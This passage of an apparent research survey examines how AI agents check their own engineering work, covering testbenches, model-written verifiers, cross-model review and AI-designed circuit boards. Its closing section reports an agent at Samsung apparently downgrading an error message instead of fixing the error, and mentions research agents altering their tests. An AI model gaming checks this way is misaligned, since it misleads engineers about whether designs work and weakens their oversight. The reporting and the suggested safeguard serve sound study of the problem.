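5. The model compares the three highest-scoring scripts on the layouts where they disagree, and chooses one.

If two scripts give conflicting results for the same layout, at least one is wrong, and nobody needs the right answer to see that. Deciding which one is wrong is harder because the model has only its own interpretation of the rule to check them against.

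The table shows the share of rules with a correct final script, using 20 candidates.

| How the script was chosen | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft, no choice | 14.1% | 16.9% | 32.5% |
| Model reads the drafts without running them | 16.0% | 28.0% | 37.6% |
| 8 model-written test layouts | 17.3% | 39.0% | 59.4% |
| 16 model-written test layouts | 16.8% | 38.7% | 57.9% |
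| SplitTester, up to 16 layouts | 18.0% | 44.4% | 63.8% |
| At least one of the 20 drafts is correct | 23.7% | 53.8% | 72.1% |

Much of the benefit came from running the scripts, which exposed crashes. Nearly half of GPT-OSS-120B's single drafts crashed, and when the model chose among 20 drafts by reading them, it picked a crashing one just as often. With SplitTester, 4% of the chosen scripts crashed. Among scripts that ran, about 63% of single drafts and 67% of SplitTester's choices were correct, but SplitTester's choices included more scripts for hard rules, for which few drafts run.

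Doubling the number of ordinary test layouts didn't help, which fits the probability model's prediction for checks that miss the same errors. Layouts aimed at a specific disagreement added about five percentage points for the two GPT-OSS models and less than one for Qwen3.

For about one rule in 12, GPT-OSS-120B had written a correct script but SplitTester chose a wrong one. In a test with ten candidates, removing the final comparison and relying only on the model's predicted verdicts lowered success from 58.0% to 55.5%. Removing the predictions and keeping the comparison lowered it to 57.1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the model is better at inventing a revealing layout than at predicting the right verdict for it.

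### Model-written tests for digital circuits

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. To test a circuit, a testbench feeds it inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that predicts the right outputs. If one language model writes both the circuit and the reference model, a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, as *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) points out.

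*VHDLSuite* (2026), on a similar language called VHDL, describes a model's testbench that kept failing a correct circuit because one expected value was wrong. The model corrected the value in the third round of repairs, and the unchanged circuit passed all 132 comparisons. With fewer than three rounds, the system would have discarded the correct circuit.

A testbench that an agent writes for itself may add very little. MAGE, a multi-agent system, normally debugs its circuits with feedback from the same testbench that later grades them. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) hid the grading testbench, which left MAGE with only its own. MAGE then passed about as many problems as a single call to a language model with no testing.

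The graders in such experiments also have faults. The same paper found problems whose instructions specify one behaviour while the grading testbench checks for another. According to *GateTruth* (2026), two well-known sets of Verilog problems, VerilogEval and RTLLM, do not report how many deliberately faulty circuits their testbenches catch.

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates testbenches written by agents. In each of 95 tasks, the agent receives a specification and a list of the circuit's inputs and outputs. It can run its testbench on a correct circuit but can't see that circuit's code. The evaluator then runs the finished testbench on the correct circuit and on ten faulty versions, each with a plausible mistake that experts reviewed. It also tests the reference model separately, on inputs the agent didn't choose.

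| Agent | Accepts the sound circuit | Faulty circuits caught | Catches all ten | Reference model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 94.7% | 85.8% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Codex) | 94.7% | 85.7% | 52.6% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Claude Code) | 96.8% | 83.5% | 46.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 93.7% | 80.6% | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| GLM 5.3 (Claude Code) | 41.1% | 32.0% | 8.4% | 42.1% |

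GPT-6 Astra's testbenches passed about one in seven faulty circuits and rejected the correct circuit in 5 of the 95 tasks. In the probability model, a pass from such a testbench would multiply the odds that a circuit is correct by nearly seven, raising confidence from 60% to about 91%. That figure is probably too high for an agent testing its own work, because the agent has no correct circuit to try its testbench on, and its own mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones.

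The results show signs of that second problem. Of the 90 testbenches by GPT-6 Astra that accepted the correct circuit, 26 contained a wrong reference model. Qian and colleagues explain that an agent develops its inputs and its reference model together, so both can leave out the same complication.

Only 21% of GPT-6 Astra's submissions met all of the benchmark's requirements, but the requirements were strict. The testbench also had to exercise at least 90% of the circuit by each of four measures, which the agent never saw. Only 35 submissions did, and ten of those missed at least one faulty circuit.

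Qian and colleagues examined 50 of the agent's failures. In 35 the tests were insufficient, in 13 the reference model was wrong, and in two the simulation took too long. In the finite element records, too, gaps in test coverage were far more common than errors shared by the tests and the code.

One of the 35 concerned a network filter that should accept packets with the type code 0x0800. The agent tested some wrong codes, but not the one that differs from 0x0800 only in the last bit, so a faulty filter that ignored that bit passed. Additional random codes were unlikely to catch the fault, because only one of the 65,535 wrong codes reveals it. The agent needed to anticipate the mistake and test that specific code.

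Some systems check a testbench before using it. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes CorrectBench, which has a model write a batch of imperfect circuits from the specification and runs the testbench on all of them. If most of the circuits disagree with the testbench in some situation, the system assumes the testbench is wrong and has the model revise it. CorrectBench produces a satisfactory testbench for about 70% of problems. But the method works only if the circuits fail in different ways. If most of them share a misreading of the specification, the system treats a correct testbench as faulty. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with separately written programs.

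People leave gaps in their tests as well. In *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026), a model-written testbench found a real fault that a hand-written one had missed. The circuit, a bridge between two data buses, repeated some transfers, but only when transfers arrived back to back while the receiving side was making the bridge wait. The hand-written testbench didn't cover that combination.

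### Tests that repeat their author's assumptions

Two studies of ordinary software examine more closely how an author's assumptions carry over into a test. In *VerifierBench* (October 2026), 19 models wrote verifiers, programs that check whether any proposed solution to a task is valid. The verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. The Verilog testbenches wrongly rejected correct designs less often, probably because their authors could try them on a correct circuit.

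One task involved a repair to Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The agent's verifier rejected any repair that changed certain protected files, including some named `__init__.py`, although the task didn't forbid such changes. To test the verifier, the agent wrote a correct repair, which edited `query.py`, and some faulty ones. It fixed technical problems until the correct repair passed and the faulty ones failed, then submitted the verifier. In the evaluation, the verifier rejected four valid repairs.

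The study calls this confirmatory self-testing. The agent confirmed that its verifier accepted one solution, but that solution relied on the same assumption as the verifier. A valid repair in `fields/__init__.py` would have exposed the error, but the faulty repairs couldn't, because an overly strict verifier also rejects them.

Besides the eight cases of this kind mentioned earlier, *VerifierBench* describes eight others in which the agent never got even its own valid solution to pass, and said so when it submitted. All 16 cases were chosen to explain failures, not to show how common they are. High reasoning effort did not solve the problem. It changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score by half a point in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 points in another. At high effort, the agent also used all 20 allowed test runs far more often, in 77 of 127 tasks instead of four in the first harness, which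 could leave none for testing the finished verifier.

An agent that checks only its own design may never notice an unjustified condition in the check, because its design will usually satisfy that condition. A forgotten condition is just as hard to notice, and of the two errors it is the one that lets a faulty design pass.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, compared the mistakes that models and people make on programming problems. Models' errors clustered much more tightly than people's. Tests built mainly from model output were far better at catching models' mistakes than people's, but they weren't thorough even for models' code. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed one benchmark's tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of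 those to hard ones.

In another experiment, researchers collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each, and had models write 50 tests per problem. These tests usually caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and caught every wrong program for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions easily passed the models' own tests. All of these models are now old.

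Ma and colleagues give a formula for why writing more tests stops helping. If a single test catches a given fault with probability $p$, and the tests' results have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ tests are worth only about $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}, \qquad P(\text{caught}) \lesssim 1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

With the invented values $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, a hundred tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones and catch the fault about 83% of the time. A hundred independent tests would almost never miss it. Even an unlimited number of correlated tests is equivalent to only 20 independent ones and catches the fault 88% of the time. The detection rate on the contest problems levelled off in much the same way.

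### A new conversation or a new model

If an author's assumptions carry over into the tests, another author could write the tests. This could be the same model in a new conversation, without the reasoning that led to the design, or a different model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compares these two options in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services and wrote tests for them. A verifier that hadn't seen the builder's conversation then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The verifier was either Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-5.5. Sion and April ran all the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults and repeated the whole procedure five times.

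| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Tests that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builder, Sonnet 5.5 | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, new conversation, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5, new conversation, specification then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Starting a new conversation helped, but switching to another company's model did not. Sonnet 5.5 in a new conversation caught 11 of the faults more often than the builder did, and one less often. GPT-5.5 caught 13 less often than Sonnet 5.5 did in the new conversation, and none more often. The experiment included only one model from another company, so the second result may only mean that GPT-5.5 is worse at writing tests.

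The 95.4% also reflects extra help that the verifiers received after seeing the code. They were given up to six altered programs that their tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them. The specification-only tests were written without that help and still outperformed the builder's, so the new conversation probably accounts for some of the improvement.

A more serious limit is that all the builder's programs were correct, so there was no misreading for its tests to share. The experiment therefore can't show whether a fresh reader would catch an author's misunderstandings, only that a fresh reader thinks of cases the author forgot to test. For instance, the builder correctly tied each payment key to a user, but never tested what would happen if the key belonged to a login session instead.

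Even a small share of wrong tests can block a correct program if it has to pass all of them. The full set of tests that Sonnet 5.5 wrote in a new conversation would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 runs, after the researchers allowed for a bug in their test software. GPT-5.5's tests would have blocked none. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification leaves open.

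Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026) varied who reads the finished work, whereas Sion and April varied who writes the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (Python programs, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. Opus reviewed the work in either the original conversation or a new one, and three other models also reviewed it. Every reviewer outside the original conversation saw only the finished work. The full experiment had 900 review sessions. The table shows averages per session.

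| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched no planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 73.8% |
| Opus 4.6, same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new conversation | 27.1% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 72.5% |

The last column probably overstates the false alarms, because it also counts reports of real errors that were not planted. On a score that combines the two columns, only the repeated review differed significantly from Opus in a new conversation among the other reviewers in the table, and it scored worse.

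The reviewers did differ in which errors they found. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one found. Two reviews by Opus in new conversations overlapped by 52% on average. Opus reviews from new conversations overlapped by 60% with those from the original conversation, so a new conversation hardly changed which errors Opus found. The reviews from new conversations overlapped by 46% with GPT-5.4's and by 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

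Because of this, a mixed pair of reviewers found more errors. In the first run, one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus found 64. But of the 145 errors for which Song could compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference could easily be chance, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

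The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program matched the reviews to Korean descriptions of the errors, partly by keyword, but in the first run 20 of the 30 reviews by Opus in a new conversation were in English. Song warns that the program may have undercounted the English reviews. The records of the Opus reviews are transcriptions that nobody can check against the original output. Song excluded one run because its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

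The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Replacing the original model with one from another company didn't bring a significant improvement in either. Song's gain came from adding a second model to the first, which Sion and April didn't try. An extra reviewer is useful if its blind spots partly differ from the first reviewer's, but that difference doesn't make up for a replacement that finds fewer errors. The models still share some blind spots, as the study of more than 350 models would suggest.

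In a third experiment, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether 12 models could judge short Verilog circuits against a specification by reading them, without simulation. Each of the 114 specifications had one correct and one faulty circuit, and the models saw one circuit at a time. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, often because they misapplied a Verilog rule or invented a requirement.

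Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 98% of the correct circuits and 3.5% of the faulty ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a circuit is correct by about 28. GPT-4.1 accepted only 41% of the correct circuits and 1.8% of the faulty ones, so its approval is almost as informative, multiplying the odds by about 23. But an agent that acted on GPT-4.1's rejections would rework most of its correct designs and might break some of them.

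Mahmud asked each of three models for five answers per circuit and took the majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly because at least 93% of the circuits received five identical verdicts. A vote among three models from different companies only matched the best single model, at 97.4%. Some models did better when they wrote their reasoning before their verdict, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. When the verdict came first, Gemma 4 once declared a circuit correct and then explained why it was faulty.

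Mahmud's results also suggest that planted faults are easier to catch than real ones. On 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults left by other language models, but only 9 of 504 artificial faults made by changing a single operation. DVBench, Sion and April, and Song all relied on planted faults, though some were subtler than a changed operation. If the same difference applies to their tasks, reviewers will miss more of an agent's real mistakes than those studies suggest.

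### New facts for the checker

In several of these experiments, adding information helped more than changing who read the check. In *Rule2DRC*, Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B without the scripting language's manual. Supplying the manual raised the success rate of single drafts by more than 20 percentage points, several times the gain from adding SplitTester to ordinary test layouts. Datasheet facts about each chip's pins had similarly helped circuit-board agents.

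Ma and colleagues found something similar with reference solutions. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, their tests caught every known wrong program for 11.3% of the problems from one contest site. The figure was 23.4% when the inputs were random and a correct human solution computed the expected outputs. Adding hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, raised it to 28.0%. The best method, which showed the model both correct and incorrect human programs, caught 90.6% of wrong programs on their own benchmark. The incorrect programs gave the model examples of mistakes it might not have identified on its own.

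The new information can also be a recording of what the design did. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) uses four circuits from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and the tests that come with them. These tests are mature but still miss some faults. For example, the test for a circuit that generates pulses compares only pulses whose period matches its prediction and silently skips the rest, so a fault that changes the period passes.

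The researchers planted faults in the circuits and kept 68 that changed the behaviour but passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the specification and a recording of the circuit's signals during those tests, without seeing the circuit's code. It noticed the effect of 55 of the 68 faults.

Opus next used a short extract of the code to write assertions, which are statements about the circuit that should always hold. A formal verification program tried to prove each assertion or find a counterexample. For 41 faults, at least one assertion failed on the faulty circuit and held on the original. Assertions that Opus wrote from the specification and signal names alone caught only 11. The comparison isn't quite even, because this simpler version wrote one set of assertions per circuit instead of one per fault. Still, Opus could see behaviour in the recording that it would otherwise have had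 to guess at.

The specification was a less reliable source. Of the 167 assertions that reached the formal check, 86 also failed on the original circuit, many because they followed the documentation. For example, OpenTitan's documentation says that disabling a channel of its pattern generator resets the channel, but the circuit keeps the channel running until the pattern ends. This contradiction accounts for all 31 false assertions about the pattern generator.

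The experiment could discard those assertions automatically because the original circuit was available for comparison. A real project has no copy known to be free of faults, so, as Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues point out, an engineer has to look at each failed assertion and decide whether the circuit or the assertion is wrong.

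## Reports from built boards and commercial tools

An engineer who can't tell whether a circuit or its test is wrong can build the circuit and measure it. SPICE simulates only what is in the netlist, so it misses any property of the finished board's parts and copper that nobody thought to include.

### What a measurement adds to a simulation

Suppose an engineer solders the low-pass filter into the instrument and measures its output with an oscilloscope. A slow signal appears at half the expected amplitude because the next stage's 10 kΩ input loads the filter. The agent forgot that load when it wrote the netlist, but the measurement includes it because the next stage is physically connected.

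Measurements also reveal differences between a part and its model. Many ceramic capacitors lose capacitance under a steady voltage, sometimes more than half, but the netlist line `C1 out 0 10u` describes a capacitor that stays at 10 µF at any voltage. A chip's real pin order may differ from the schematic. In Yoshioka's experiment, the extraction program miscounted the coupling between wires, which a manufactured converter would still have had.

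A measurement also depends on its test setup, though. If the engineer tests the filter board alone on a bench, its only load is the oscilloscope's input, typically 1 MΩ. The measured cutoff is then 1.01 kHz, about 1% from the simulated value. Both results leave out the next stage's 10 kΩ input, so an agent could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. Only a test with the next stage connected would expose the fault.

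In April 2026 Lucas Gerads demonstrated a setup that connects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a SPICE simulator and an oscilloscope, so that the agent can compare a simulated circuit with the real one. The agent mostly writes code, runs the tools and analyses the data, and doesn't have to invent a circuit from a description in words. The setup also helps with programming microcontrollers, because the agent can measure the signals its code produces.

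A mismatch between simulation and measurement is more informative than a failed simulation, but it still needs interpreting. A measured cutoff of 1.1 kHz would fit a capacitor at the edge of a 10% tolerance, while a cutoff of 2.0 kHz with half the expected amplitude would point to a second 10 kΩ resistance. An agent that was mistaken about which node the probe was on might change a correct netlist. Gerads recommends telling the agent how the hardware is set up instead of letting it guess. The demonstration shows that such a loop is practical, but finding out how many design faults it would catch needs a controlled test.

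### Three prototypes designed by Claude

The best-known designs that have been built so far are the speakerphone, voice-assistant hub and handheld virtual pet that Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 designed all three, and Diode Computers, a company that designs and manufactures circuit boards, assembled them. The prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry.

Claude was asked for a speakerphone in the form of a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna formed from the board's own copper. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that Claude produced specifications, schematics, component placement, copper routing, a 3D-printable enclosure, firmware and a parts list. Claude modelled the designs in computer-aided design software. Human engineers assembled the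 prototypes and ran the firmware under Claude's direction.

According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), Claude revised the speakerphone's layout by moving some signals to other pins of a chip, which freed space and eased the routing. Many chips allow this because firmware can assign one function to any of several pins. But the change affects the schematic, the layout and the firmware, and a check that compares the layout with the schematic will pass as long as both contain the new pin, even if that pin can't do the job. Running the finished device directly tests whether the pin works.

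On the hub, Claude routed the USB and Ethernet connections first, one pair of tracks at a time, and redrew paths where they crossed. That avoided the mistake in *PCBRouteAgent*, where two USB data lines took separate paths. According to Rhodes, earlier Claude models made more basic mistakes, such as facing connectors the wrong way and placing supporting parts too far from the chips they served.

Anthropic's claim covers only the circuitry, so the firmware or cases may still have needed changes. The circuitry is the most expensive part to get wrong, because a wiring fault in the copper may mean a new batch of boards, whereas an engineer can reload firmware in minutes and reprint a plastic case overnight.

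Three working prototypes also leave the success rate very uncertain. Even if Claude attempted only these three, a model that succeeded on 37% of such boards would get all three right about one time in 20. If Claude made more attempts, the three successes are even weaker evidence. On PCB Gym, an internal test of placement and routing, Fable 5.2 scored 69% and Fable 5 scored 25%, which suggests progress but also a fair number of failures.

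The speakerphone has worked for weeks, but Rhodes reports that Anthropic can't yet tell how durable the three devices are or whether they could be certified for sale. Certification matters particularly for a device with a radio, because a board can hold a good Bluetooth connection while emitting interference at other frequencies that its owner would never notice. Likewise, an Ethernet link that works on a desk doesn't show how much margin it has with a longer cable or on a hot day.

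Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Diode sells boards that it designs with Claude's help. Both companies benefit from the result, and they chose which devices to build.

### The earlier work with Diode

A little over a year earlier, Anthropic and Diode had started with much smaller tasks, such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs to run. This work produces a reference design, which is one chip with its supporting components, ready for use in a larger board.

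Ur Rehman of Diode reports that the company's engineers and models wrote the schematics for these in Zener, an open-source language that Diode created, and that software turned the result into a KiCad project. Zener builds on a subset of Python, which models already know well. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Pearce, 2026) lists scarce training data and poor integration with existing board tools among the main technical obstacles in the field. Zener helps with both because it resembles Python and compiles to KiCad.

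To make a reference design, the model drafts a module from the datasheet and a few good examples. Diode's software checks the draft and returns any critical problems for correction, and a person reviews the result. This process produced about 250 designs in two weeks, some for complicated chips. The designs also served as examples in the effort to make Claude better at electrical engineering.

Diode's engineers then compared designs from successive models. The result is usually reported as it is in a daily.dev summary, which says that electrical engineers preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's reference designs to those of earlier versions 8 times out of 10. Gend's *Claude + Diode Zener* reports that in blind comparisons, the engineers preferred Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4 by 82% to 18%, but to the larger Opus 4 by only 60% to 40%. The 8-in-10 figure therefore matches the comparison with the weaker model,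 Sonnet 4. If there were only 50 comparisons with Opus 4, a split at least as uneven as 60% to 40% would occur about a fifth of the time even if the engineers had no preference.

An engineer can also prefer one design when both have faults, perhaps because it follows Zener's conventions better, so a preference doesn't establish that the circuit works. Hiding the model's name removes one source of bias, but the judges still came from the company that had helped train the model.

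Ur Rehman calls simulation "ground truth" and says its results "don't lie". The solver is trustworthy, but the component values it is given may not match the built circuit. Ur Rehman's example is a twin-T notch filter, which removes one frequency by sending the signal along two paths that cancel out. With perfectly matched components, the simulated cancellation is complete. If the resistor to ground in one path is off by a fraction $\varepsilon$, about $\varepsilon/8$ of the unwanted signal gets through, so a 5% error limits the reduction to about 44 dB. A simulation with nominal values misses this leakage, which a measurement of the built filter would show.

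Diode's stronger safeguard is probably the Registry, its private library of modules that have already worked in real projects, some of them through environmental testing and volume production. Each module includes a schematic and a tested piece of layout. Claude therefore starts a new board with circuits that people have measured. The remaining work is mostly connecting the modules, which is where the low-pass filter went wrong. The filter and the next stage could each have been sound on their own, with the fault appearing only once they were connected.

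Diode Computers' publicity varies on how much people still do. In its funding announcement, the company promises customers an "automated schematic engineer, layout specialist, and manufacturing liaison", but Ur Rehman writes that engineers sign off on every design.

### OpenAI's device and two hobby projects

Six days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* described a device for talking to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI wanted to see whether GPT-6 Astra could create a device without direct human edits. Astra chose the components and designed the board, case, internal supports, interface and firmware.

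A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), adds that two employees did this as a side project in less than a week and a contract manufacturer made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. OpenAI acknowledged that the design would need several more rounds of review and changes before production, because Astra didn't always allow for the manufacturer's capabilities, tolerances or the details of assembly.

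An agent's own checks can easily miss these problems. A design-rule check (DRC) can't detect that the chosen factory's limits are coarser than those in the check's settings. A case can fit its board exactly in the design software and still fail to fit on the assembly line, where every part is slightly larger or smaller than its drawing.

*Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) is a first-hand account with less at stake commercially. Svensson asked Claude for a rack-mounted synthesizer module that could play chords, about 61 mm wide, with a display, a filter and parts that were available to buy. After some discussion, Claude finished the design, including the software, in about half an hour of work. Simpler boards had previously taken Svensson several evenings.

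When the parts arrived, Svensson measured them because their documentation was incomplete, and the measurements led to a small revision of the board before Svensson ordered it. The finished module worked when first switched on, which surprised its owner, who had set aside a weekend for repairs. This was a success, but a person's measurements had already helped correct the board.

The build had two other problems. Svensson burnt out a resistor during an early test by leaving a multimeter on the wrong setting. The control knobs are also so close together that Svensson calls the ergonomics "terrible" and suspects the spacing was overlooked because Claude has no fingers. DRC did not catch this because it tests the distance between pieces of copper, and nobody had set a minimum distance between knobs.

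The electronics were also not very demanding. A ready-made processor board performs most of the module's functions, and the new board mainly carries power, control signals and sound to and from it. A demonstration video in the post shows that the module plays, but the post gives no measurements of noise or distortion. Svensson wonders how Claude would manage a purely analogue module, where success depends much more on the circuit itself.

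Hobbyists have had mixed results with mechanical parts as well. In *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?*, Scheffers (2026) describes a digital clock by Lee Hutchinson, who isn't a mechanical engineer and had language models design the case. Scheffers says they did so only "somewhat-successfully". Along with the problems in OpenAI's tolerances and Svensson's knobs, this suggests that built projects often have trouble with how parts fit and feel. Agents have good free checkers for copper and schematics, but far fewer for physical problems such as a knob that is hard to turn.

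These accounts probably overstate how often such projects succeed. A company is more likely to announce a device that works than one that doesn't, and a hobbyist whose board does nothing may never write about it. The failures that people do report tend to be harmless or amusing.

Svensson's whole project cost about $200 and the boards came in a week, so redoing them after a mistake would have been cheap and quick. For commercial teams, Dumont and colleagues estimate that one extra manufacturing run costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay. Posch points out that a production board has to handle all the edge cases, be validated by several independent engineers and pass stringent testing, so a prototype that works on a desk is only at the start of that process.

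### Reviewing schematics against datasheets

A wasted manufacturing run is so expensive that companies will pay for a tool that finds mistakes beforehand. Dumont and colleagues built DRCY, a review system that looks for wrong connections an electrical rule check (ERC) can't detect, such as a reset pin that isn't wired to the circuit shown in its datasheet.

Another of their examples is a voltage regulator, which uses two resistors to set its output:

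$$V_{\text{out}} = V_{\text{ref}}\left(1+\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)$$

With a reference voltage of 0.8 V, 31.6 kΩ for $R_1$ and 10 kΩ for $R_2$, the output is about 3.3 V. If the designer swaps the resistors, the output is about 1.05 V, and a chip that needs 3.3 V won't start. ERC reports no error in either case because both resistors are connected. A reviewer has to take the reference voltage and the formula from the datasheet and calculate the output voltage.

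DRCY runs when an engineer submits a schematic for review:

1. One agent sorts the parts on each page into groups that work together, such as a regulator with its resistors and capacitors.
2. Other agents find the datasheets, pick the relevant pages and extract pin functions, electrical limits and recommended circuits.
3. Several copies of a review agent compare each group with the extracted facts, pin by pin.
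4. Another agent combines their findings, giving more weight to errors that several copies reported and re-examining those that only one did.
5. A last agent groups errors with a common cause, and DRCY posts them as comments on the design.

A ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components takes less than 20 minutes.

Going back to the datasheet gives the reviewer facts that the designer may have overlooked, and in several of the earlier experiments new facts helped more than a new reader. The repeated reviews probably add less, because all the copies work from the same extraction. If it swaps two pins, every copy can make the same mistake. DRCY scores each extraction and tries up to five sources if the score is low. But the score measures how completely the extraction covers features, pins and example circuits, so a complete list with two pins swapped could still score well.

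The paper gives no figures for how many real faults DRCY finds or how many sound connections it wrongly reports as faults. Its evaluation is a live demonstration on a design with planted errors. Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, which sells the platform DRCY runs on, and they describe regular use at large companies, including an autonomous-vehicle firm and a space company. That is some evidence that engineers find the comments worth reading, but it doesn't show how accurate they are.

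False alarms matter a great deal for a tool like this. Suppose a board has 600 connections, two of them wrong, and the reviewer mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones. The engineer then gets about six false reports and at most two real ones. At 5%, there would be about 30 false reports, and the engineer might reasonably stop reading the tool's output.

DRCY links each of its comments to the datasheet and highlights the relevant part of the schematic, which makes the comments easier to check. Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026) treats this kind of traceability as a requirement for using AI review in engineering. The advice is sensible, though its writer, Daniel Rhodin, comes from E-Sharp, a company with an interest in design review.

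### Tools described as self-verifying

In July 2026 Siemens and Nvidia announced "self-verifying" agents for designing chips and circuit boards. The agents are part of Siemens's Fuse system. According to Evertiq's *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows* (2026), they "continuously validate" their decisions against deterministic, physics-based engines. Siemens expects better designs, faster results and more reliable use of tools.

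Deterministic engines are more consistent than a language model's opinion, which is an advantage, but they would also pass the filter without its load every time. The label "self-verifying" accurately describes an agent that runs checks on its own work, but it would mislead a customer who took it to mean that those checks determine whether the design is right.

Evertiq's article is based on the press release and quotes an executive from each company. It contains no error rate, no comparison with agents that lack the new features, and no count of designs that passed the agents' checks but failed later. Siemens sells the design software, Nvidia sells the processors, and both stand to gain when agents run more simulations. The benchmark Nvidia released with ChipAgents is more informative than the announcement, but it didn't test the Siemens system.

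Siemens has also published a more cautious view. On its podcast page *Trust is good, control is better*, Antonio Becerra Esteban of CELUS, another company in AI-assisted electronics design, says that "electronic engineers have to be the owners of every step". Becerra Esteban wouldn't want to be the engineer who trusted an AI router without checking anything.

Smaller companies use "verified" loosely too. *Cursor for circuit boards*, Copperhead's page for an open-source agent, shows a demonstration in which a user asks for a USB-C power input. Within 17 seconds, the agent adds the connector and two resistors, notes a budget of 1.5 A at 5 V, runs ERC and reports the change as verified. The resistors signal to the charger that a device is attached, and the agent correctly gives each of the connector's two configuration pins the separate resistor it needs. If the agent had joined both pins to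 a single resistor, ERC would probably have given the same result, but the device would get no power through certain cables. ERC doesn't test whether the charger can supply 1.5 A either. Copperhead also shows a board it designed, a pocket Morse key, and building that board was a better test than the check in the demonstration.

Samsung's chip-design division, System LSI, uses Claude Code. TechSpot's *Samsung says Claude Code can cut chip design work* (2026), citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reports that work which usually takes weeks took days, but it also mentions serious mistakes. In one, according to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*, the agent apparently downgraded an error message instead of fixing the error.

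Most design tools let the user choose which problems count as errors and which as warnings, so changing these settings can clear the errors from a report without fixing the design. The engine worked correctly, but the agent changed the acceptance criterion. The agents that Hamdi and colleagues studied sometimes did the same with their tests, but those were research tasks, whereas Samsung's engineers were designing products. A company can easily prevent this failure by keeping the severity settings in a file that the agent can read but not change.
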